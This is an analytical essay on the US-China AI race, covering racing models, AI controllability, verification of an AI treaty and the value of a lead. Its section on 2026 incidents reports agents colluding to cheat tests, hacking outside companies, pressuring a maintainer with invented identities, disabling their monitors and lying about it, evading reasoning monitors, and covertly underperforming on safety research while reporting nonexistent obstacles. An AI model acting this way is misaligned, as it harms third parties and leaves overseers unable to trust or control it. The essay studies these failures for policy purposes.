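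Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a reason to think that a second racer adds to the danger. If both states run risky tests, each state's safety depends partly on the other's care, so its own precautions achieve less. Each state takes only half the precautions it would take if the winner's care alone mattered (unless it would have taken full precautions anyway), assuming that enmity is at its maximum, both states' care counts equally, and neither knows its own capability. The case for unilateral restraint depends on this kind of effect, though the model can't show how large it would be for AI.

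Safety research can also lead states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have held back, because it lowers the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that decide at each stage whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Disaster is always worse than defeat in the model. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the weaker state can wait, and above 20 percent both can, at least until the weaker one catches up. With greater enmity, the risk has to be higher before they wait.

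A modest improvement in safety could therefore lead states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone. In the payoff example, if engineers cut p from 5 percent to 3 percent, a state would do better by racing even if its rival held back. Two states that had been holding back would start to race, and the chance of losing control would rise from zero to 3 percent. This complicates the proposal that the United States give away its safety research. Sharing would still help if the states were already racing, or if the research made the technology very safe.

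A lead can also be dangerous. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, but gambles on unsafe technology if it is highly hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning. In that case, the risk to both sides falls when the laggard catches up. American chip controls could therefore make China more reckless if they held it back but left it a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard, since reducing the hostility between the rivals may work better.

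### What leaders believe about the risk

Governments act on their estimates of p. Suppose the true value is 10 percent, but American leaders think it is 2 percent and Chinese leaders know the true value. The Americans will race whatever China does, and the Chinese, seeing this, will race too unless they think joining in would add a lot to the danger. If both race, each country's expected payoff at the true value of p is −78 instead of 60. The same could happen if both governments knew the true value but each thought the other put p at 2 percent.

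Robert Jervis, who described the conditions that worsen the security dilemma, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that explaining leaders' decisions requires knowing how they see the world. Leaders tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe, and often think a rival is more hostile than it is. Jervis also noticed that people's opinions on separate questions are more closely linked than they should be. A person's view of the health effects of nuclear testing should not depend on what he thinks of Soviet intentions, but Americans who favoured a test ban usually thought that testing damaged health, did little for weapons and increased tension with Moscow, while opponents usually disagreed on all three points.

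Opinions about AI may line up in the same way. An official who fears China has a reason to want AI to be easy to control, because otherwise the policy he favours would be reckless, but he has no particular reason to think it is. Trump, for example, dismissed the danger and insisted on staying ahead of China. People who want a slowdown may make the opposite mistake, thinking that AI is uncontrollable and China is harmless. Amodei, by contrast, fears both China and losing control of AI.

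Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of a mistaken belief about a rival's strength. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The false estimate helps explain the early American build-up, but correcting a government's beliefs does not always change its policy. Even after learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than a thousand missiles by 1965.

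A government also has a reason to mislead its rival about p. If American leaders privately thought the risk was 1 percent, they would gain by persuading China that racing was too dangerous and then racing alone. Chinese officials who suspect this will discount American warnings, even correct ones. They might give more weight to tests their own engineers ran.

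## How far advanced AI can be controlled

Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of superintelligence, because nobody has built it. People who want the United States to race therefore have to make assumptions about control, often several at once.

### Four assumptions

Arguments for racing tend to run these claims together:

- The winner can control its own system.
- The leading country will in fact spend its lead on safety.
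- A rival's system is dangerous chiefly because the rival controls it.
- Methods that work on present systems will work on far stronger ones.

Anyone who wants superintelligence for decisive advantage must assume that the winner can control it, since a weapon nobody can control gives its owner no power. The exploitation objection depends on the same assumption, that a rival who cheats could control what it builds.

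Aschenbrenner and Amodei defend a lead over China partly because it would allow more time for safety work, so they have to assume the lead will be used that way. Trump doesn't need that assumption because he dismisses the danger. When Bessent says America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead, he assumes that a strong system controlled by China would be worse than one nobody controls.

People who expect present methods to keep working can already be confident that superintelligence can be controlled. Those who don't can still favour racing, but they have to expect researchers to find better methods in time, which depends on how the leader uses its lead. A government that only wants better drones needs to control only the systems it uses, and only about as well as it controls its other weapons.

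### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt found with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The agents had a general method of cheating within hours, then spent days trying to fool the program that marked the test. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked.

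Greenblatt found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), his fellow investigator Ajeya Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. It called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

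This is a known weakness of reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding results. Rendall and colleagues explain that the reward is only a proxy for what the engineers want, and that capable systems often find other ways to earn it. The July agents attacked another company to get a high mark, even though they were not seeking power.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, saw little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. They also relied on AI agents to review the records, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators didn't think this agent had deceived them but could not confirm this.

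Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents that other companies soon reported. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, a mistake in the test setup had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had told its models that they were in a fictional exercise. These cases support the critics who blame careless security.

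It is harder to explain that way a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and projects in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute found no harm from these actions, and it had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products. But Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift" the model from its attack, even after it was told that real people were involved. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

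In October, two OpenAI agents on routine coding jobs disabled or removed their monitoring systems, and one told a programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed other instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That count would rise if people used more agents or journalists paid more attention, even if the agents behaved no worse. In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents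 of lost control at OpenAI, but he has not yet proved them.

### Grounds for confidence

Developers have rated the risk of catastrophe from their own models as low. In a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged it very unlikely, though not impossible, that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed to one. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. The 2026 incidents don't refute that rating, since none came close to a catastrophe. But the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do much harm gets weaker with every new model, and the companies are assessing their own models.

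The developers also stopped the agents, and the reported damage was small. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 deleted some of a real business's records, but no company has reported a system that it still can't shut down. However, the developers were slow to notice what their agents were doing. OpenAI staff missed the agents' collusion for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and announced it about a week before OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

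OpenAI has since looked for weaknesses more systematically. In September it set teams of agents to break out of their own restrictions and repaired the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes its claim that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim does not rule out harder routes. METR and Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Greenblatt works, said in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

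Outsiders may soon know more about how AI models misbehave. OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' misconduct in September, and in November it agreed to give four outside groups access to unreleased models, training data and source code. METR wants such access to find out why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR would need to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Until someone does this kind of investigation, a fix may stop one kind of misconduct without addressing its cause.

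### Do leads go to safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some development time for safety in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, for 11 days, after one gained access to the internet. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. OpenAI also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its better performance came with unauthorised behaviour.

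This shows that a leading company will sometimes pause when it is frightened, even with competitors close behind. But OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of America's lead, which ChinaTalk puts at six or seven months, and each covered only part of one company's work. Other American companies kept training, so the country's lead may not have shrunk at all. OpenAI also spent the September pause mainly on containing its agents, while Aschenbrenner had in mind months of research into giving AI systems the right goals.

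Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its next models. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Since the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still behave better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself.

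Before its pause last summer, Anthropic had changed its rules. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Aschenbrenner would see the logic, since a company without a lead would fall behind if it paused. But the best American companies are often so close together that none has a significant lead. In that case, the policy would not require Anthropic to stop, however dangerous its models became. The pause last summer went further than this policy required.

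All of this evidence concerns companies, while the realist argument is about states. The US government has not used any of the country's lead to slow AI development, and Trump has said he won't. However, OpenAI says its agreements with outside evaluators help it comply with a voluntary agreement with the White House, so the government may have had some influence on safety work.

A longer lead would not change this by itself either. IFP wants to extend the lead to gain time, but it also proposes setting thresholds in advance that define which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into putting existing AI to use. The plan would give people a reason to believe the second assumption, but the government has not adopted it.

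### Whose failure, whose weapon

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a health statistics website run by the government of Australia, an American ally. No government had ordered it to. The agent reached no personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose this. The incident counts against the view that a rival's AI is dangerous chiefly because the rival controls it, since on that view Americans and their allies should have little to fear from American companies' systems.

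Chinese developers have also had trouble controlling their models. In December 2025, researchers working on ROME, an agent built on an Alibaba model, reported that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The White House alleges that some Chinese developers have also distilled American models, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a distilled model can pick up dangerous skills without the original model's safeguards. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this, but if it is right, some Chinese models could be dangerous because their makers control them poorly.

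There is also good evidence that states use AI they do control against each other. Anthropic reportedly placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to help with cyberattacks, presumably on China and Iran (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

So the third assumption is reasonable for the AI that spies and soldiers use now, but less so as systems act more on their own. The selfish case for sharing safety research with China gets stronger as a Chinese system becomes more likely to escape.

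### Stronger systems

Cotra thinks better security around test environments won't be enough, and calls relying on it a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if their motives stay the same, they will look for new security holes. In her view, developers have to change what the agents are trying to do.

It is hard to check what goals an AI system has, because its behaviour doesn't reveal them. An agent whose goal is honesty and one whose only goal is a high score will both give honest answers as long as honesty scores well. Engineers have tried to tell them apart by testing models in unfamiliar situations and by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. Both methods are getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.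 thezvi notes that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

An OpenAI study published in November shows how a failure can stay hidden. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes researchers who noticed Astra dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, one presented as AI safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. In most of the original cases, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misconduct.

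*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no such gap. In Astra, the gap grew from nearly nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. When the researchers excluded every case in which the model had expressed even a passing ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Excessive caution is much less sinister than sabotage, but nobody had meant to train the model to behave this way, and staff learned of it only because their projects had stalled.

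The most hopeful answer to the problem of controlling stronger systems is that AI will do the safety research itself. IFP reports an Anthropic experiment in which AI models proposed and tested ideas for solving an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. If that held for safety research in general, a lead of a few months could be worth years of human work.

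It was one problem, though, with two people for comparison, and the researchers could measure the result. Safety researchers often can't tell whether a method has worked, and would have to trust an AI's report that it had. Anthropic, which has more reason than most to trust such reports, wrote in June that it was "least certain about" how the problem gets solved, "or not". It warned that small faults in today's models could grow as models build their successors.

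### What experts think

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, said that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control from which people had no clear way to recover, but that they were improving in relevant skills such as working on their own. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. The report predates the summer's incidents, but those would not have settled the disagreement, because OpenAI regained control of its systems.

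Surveys show the same spread of opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues add that 40 percent thought power-seeking AI had at least a 50 percent chance of emerging by 2043. These answers are three years old, and most respondents build or study AI systems but do not specialise in controlling them.

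Some specialists are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. At 10 percent, the selfish government in the earlier payoff example would hold back if it thought its rival had about an even chance of doing the same. But Hubinger's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and people who fear AI are more likely to take up safety research.

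Sceptics doubt that AI will become that powerful. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so self-improving AI systems may speed up much less than people expect. Others point out that even a brilliant invention has to go through procurement and production. IFP notes that Epoch AI, which independently tracks AI progress, had seen no recent acceleration by August 2026, though Anthropic's own tests suggested one. AI may also keep improving at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, without improving as much at messier work.

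If the sceptics are right, present methods may need only small extensions, and the risk of extinction is small. But scepticism also weakens the case for racing to gain a decisive advantage. The realist position is strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent but not powerful enough to escape its makers' control permanently. That is possible, but the July agents were far weaker than that, and OpenAI still took weeks to notice what they were doing.

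The 2026 incidents show that developers do not fully control their current systems, though the repairs show that they can regain control. Neither is much evidence of whether they could control a system that could outthink them, because engineers can't test their methods on such a system before somebody builds it. Both leaders who race in the belief that they could control superintelligence and campaigners who are certain that nobody could are therefore making an assumption.

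## Could cheating be seen, and what is a lead worth?

If a government could control the AI it built, it might gain by secretly breaking an agreement to hold back. The gain would depend on how soon its rival noticed and on the value of a few months' lead.

### What inspectors could count

Anyone who has a trained model can copy it like any other file, so plans for checking compliance with an agreement usually focus on chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity.

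*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a full draft treaty on this basis. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover runs of a size that developers had already completed by 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

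Governments would have to find the chips that companies already own as well as track new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, recommends tracking chips because secret data centres are hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists ways to look for those data centres. Satellites can photograph suspect sites in infrared, and suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment have sales records. Inspectors can check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

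Finding the chips doesn't show what they are doing. The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models, so inspectors must distinguish this from training new ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. Another paper proposes a device on every cable into or out of a data centre that would record a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. An auditor could later ask the owner to send some of the data again and check that it produces the same code. A third paper shows how to rerun a model's work and get identical output, which removes the small discrepancies in which a cheat could hide information.

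Inspectors who used such methods would learn whether a company had broken a rule but little else, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### How long the tools would take

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Some verification technology is also on sale. The newest Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration of such private checks by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. He thinks companies could already use the approach widely for commercial models. The United States and China would most need to rely on it, but its designers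 did not build it to withstand a great power, and Harack would not trust it if either government tried hard to break it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. Some of these stronger checks would use devices outside the chips, for example in network equipment, which engineers might design and install in only several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace much of the existing stock. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each side might also suspect that the new features were being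 used to spy on it.

The Oxford plan also needs a neutral data centre, which the two governments would build and guard together. A company would record hashes of its work as it went along, then send the work to the centre. A program there would check that the work matched the hashes and followed the rules, without either government seeing the data.

The five-year figure from Harack and his co-authors assumes that governments try, so it is closer to a best case politically. It is not a best case technically, because it also assumes that developers could scatter their training among small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. More than a year later, IFP found that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even by an optimistic count. Aaron Scher of MIRI also co-wrote the Oxford report, so its agreement with his draft treaty is not independent evidence that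 checking can work.

Verification technology is now in small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's trial of rerunning computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team attacks the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies develop this technology, so they have an interest in its success. A sceptical review, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, concludes that current prototypes for confirming that chips are only running existing models would probably be ineffective.

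IFP thinks governments that wanted a limit before better tools were ready would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. A shutdown would be easier to check because an idle data centre uses little power, but it would also stop harmless work. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

### What inspectors could miss

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it unmonitored, below the draft treaty's lower threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing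 needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft therefore bans some AI research as well. Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors could interview them, and each government could protect whistleblowers and use its spies. A later MIRI paper adds international search warrants and automatic reviews of training code. These methods might expose a large research programme, but a handful of people with a good idea would leave little evidence. Whistleblower protection also helps much less in a country where people are afraid to accuse the government.

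Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that AI development is harder to detect and shut down when one developer spreads training over several clusters of chips, or when many volunteers contribute their own computers. In a simulation that MIRI summarises, a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, using less than $4 billion of hardware split into groups too small for regulators to track.

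A government could afford $4 billion, but hiding the purchase would be harder. At the 2025 price, that sum would buy about 8,000 groups of sixteen H100s, or 128,000 chips. The government would have to obtain the chips unnoticed, then find places, power and staff for all the groups. Scattering the chips could defeat a search for large buildings, but it would be less useful against a reliable register of chip sales.

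Agreements could do the least about models that already exist. Once a developer has trained a model that can do serious harm or automate AI research, governments have to monitor how people use it, which is more intrusive than monitoring for new training runs. Military use is even harder to monitor, and Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years of work.

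Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. Suppose satellites, chip records and informers each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The real figure could be lower, because a government that hid a project from one method might also hide it from the others. The methods work best against large projects, and a project has to be large to threaten the balance of power quickly, unless a new algorithm lets a small one do so.

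### How long is the American lead?

The further ahead a government was when it stopped, the more time it has to discover cheating. Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind the frontier, and the AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. IFP uses about eight months for Chinese and open models together. Scher and his co-authors thought in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The Stanford index that Chinese commentators cited in September puts the gap at 2.7 percent.

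These figures partly measure different things. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, so a comparison of open models could make China look further behind than it is. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and comparisons based on public releases miss that part of the lead. A percentage gap is also hard to convert into months. A gap of 2.7 percent is more than five months if the best score rises by half a percent a month, but only about six weeks if it rises by 2 percent.

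America's advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models. According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, measured by the performance of chip clusters. IFP puts the current American advantage at about ten to one. It could be 50 or 100 to one if China had only the chips it could make itself, but Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American ones. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, the kind of access that the November chip rule restricts.

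Anthropic claims that tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's best case is more than two years. It starts from the current lead of eight months and adds about seven for stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, a figure from an American industry estimate. That makes 15 months, so tighter chip controls and better protection against theft would have to add at least nine more. This is a lot to expect from chips if a tenfold advantage in them, along with America's other advantages, has produced a lead of only eight months so far. Both forecasts also depend on governments closing gaps they have left open for years.

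Suppose the leader slows to a fraction s of its former pace while the follower continues at full speed. If they were moving equally fast before, the follower catches up after

lead / (1 − s)

months. When the leader halves its pace, this is twice the lead, or 8 months for a lead of 4 and 24 months for a lead of 12.

If the follower learns partly by copying the leader, it will also slow down when the leader does. Suppose the leader works at a fraction s of its full speed, and the follower makes a share a of its progress independently. The follower then catches up after lead / [a(1 − s)] months. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, a leader with a four-month lead can work at half speed for 16 months before the follower catches up.

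The first two columns of results in the table apply this to several leads. The last two show how soon the leader must discover a rival's cheating to stay ahead, assuming the leader has stopped completely under an agreement and needs two months to restart. All figures are in months.

| Lead | Caught at half speed, no copying | Caught at half speed, half copied | Time to detect a cheat at normal speed | Time to detect a cheat at triple speed |
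|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 | Already too late |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 24 | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| 24 | 48 | 96 | 22 | 6 |

A country with an eight-month lead could tolerate fairly slow inspections as long as AI research continued at its normal pace. If its rival had automated research and tripled its speed, the country would have to discover the cheating within about three weeks. With a 24-month lead, it would still have six months, which is the best argument for extending the lead before signing an agreement.

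But extending the lead could make the agreement harder to obtain and to check. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if inspectors relied on features inside the chips. The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, which would not appear in American sales records.

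Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models would also help a slowdown less than it first appears. If copying accounts for half their progress and the United States slows to half speed, China slows too, and an eight-month American lead lasts 32 months. If the United States stopped the copying and its lead grew to 15 months, the same slowdown would use up that lead in 30 months, because China would no longer slow down when America did. The one-half share is invented, and Ding disputes the claim that Chinese companies depend on copying on a large scale. But American officials can't consistently say both that China depends on American models and that it would advance at full speed without new ones.

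### Would a small lead decide everything?

A country that fell behind because its rival cheated would not necessarily be at its rival's mercy. Let m be the number of months by which it could fall behind without losing its independence. The earlier formula for a conditional limit compared the lead with g(d + r), the months a cheat gains before its rival is back at full speed. The country keeps its independence if

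g(d + r) < lead + m

In the earlier example of automated research, the country that cheated finished ten months ahead. The other country may recover from this setback if m is 24, but it has lost if m is zero. People who think restraint would be fatal assume a small m, often without giving a reason.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would matter because AI could compress decades of military research into a few years, and the arithmetic of rapid growth supports his argument. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, an eight-month lead makes the leader's systems four times as capable, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 256 times as capable. Segal accepts that AI systems able to improve themselves could leave the followers permanently behind, though he says that superintelligence is "not a given".

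But Aschenbrenner's example of the 1991 Gulf War leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe how analysts fear AI could defeat a nuclear power. It might find submarines and mobile missile launchers for an attacker to destroy, or make a missile defence that let nothing through. James Fearon argues in RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the defender's countermeasures.

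The attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear warheads. If the rival had 300 and a first strike destroyed 97 percent of them, the remaining nine could destroy several cities. The attacker's leaders would also have to trust their AI's prediction of a war that nobody could rehearse. Fearon's argument is stronger for the next few years than for the distant future, because a government would still have to build and deploy whatever its AI invented, and its rival could see some of that happening. Nobody can show that the argument would hold against a system far more intelligent than any that exists.

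Rendall and colleagues point out that even if Fearon is right, fear of a disarming strike could make a government launch its own weapons too early in a crisis. A lead could therefore be dangerous without being decisive. Deterrence also offers no protection against losses short of conquest, such as cyberattacks or the ruin of a country's technology companies. A state that held back on AI could keep its independence and still regret falling well behind.

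Ding doubts that the decisive period will be short. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper, expected transformative AI by 2028. Ding says people have been predicting AGI within two years for as long as he has worked in the field. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that an army could put new AI capabilities into use in "weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten earlier technologies that were useful across the economy and found that adoption was slow. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics.

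He gives a more recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any of the code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. An army or an economy would have far more to reorganise. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters much less than how well each country uses the technology. Ding thinks China is weak at using it. China has large cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

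This is good evidence against the idea that the first country to build a better model will quickly have a better army. It is weaker evidence against a sudden attack, because a small team that could shut down an enemy's command network would not have to wait for the rest of the army to modernise. Missed forecasts don't settle the question, since a predicted event can still happen two years late. Ding concedes that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies, but he gives that possibility little weight.

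Theft could shorten any lead, whether a country gained it openly or by cheating. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make an advantage in AI fleeting, and IFP says that American companies cannot yet keep well-equipped foreign governments from stealing their models. The risk of theft makes an open lead less reliable as insurance, but it also reduces the expected gain from cheating. A Chinese project that secretly broke an agreement would become a prime target for American spies, who could steal the model and perhaps expose the breach.

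What a lead is worth also affects whether governments would agree to hold back. Roussel and colleagues find that the less the winner gains over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. Two governments that believed Fearon could accept slower inspections and more doubt about each other than two that believed Aschenbrenner, because each would expect to be able to recover if the other worked in secret for a few months. The exploitation objection is strongest if those months would be decisive, which is an assumption about what AI will be able to do.
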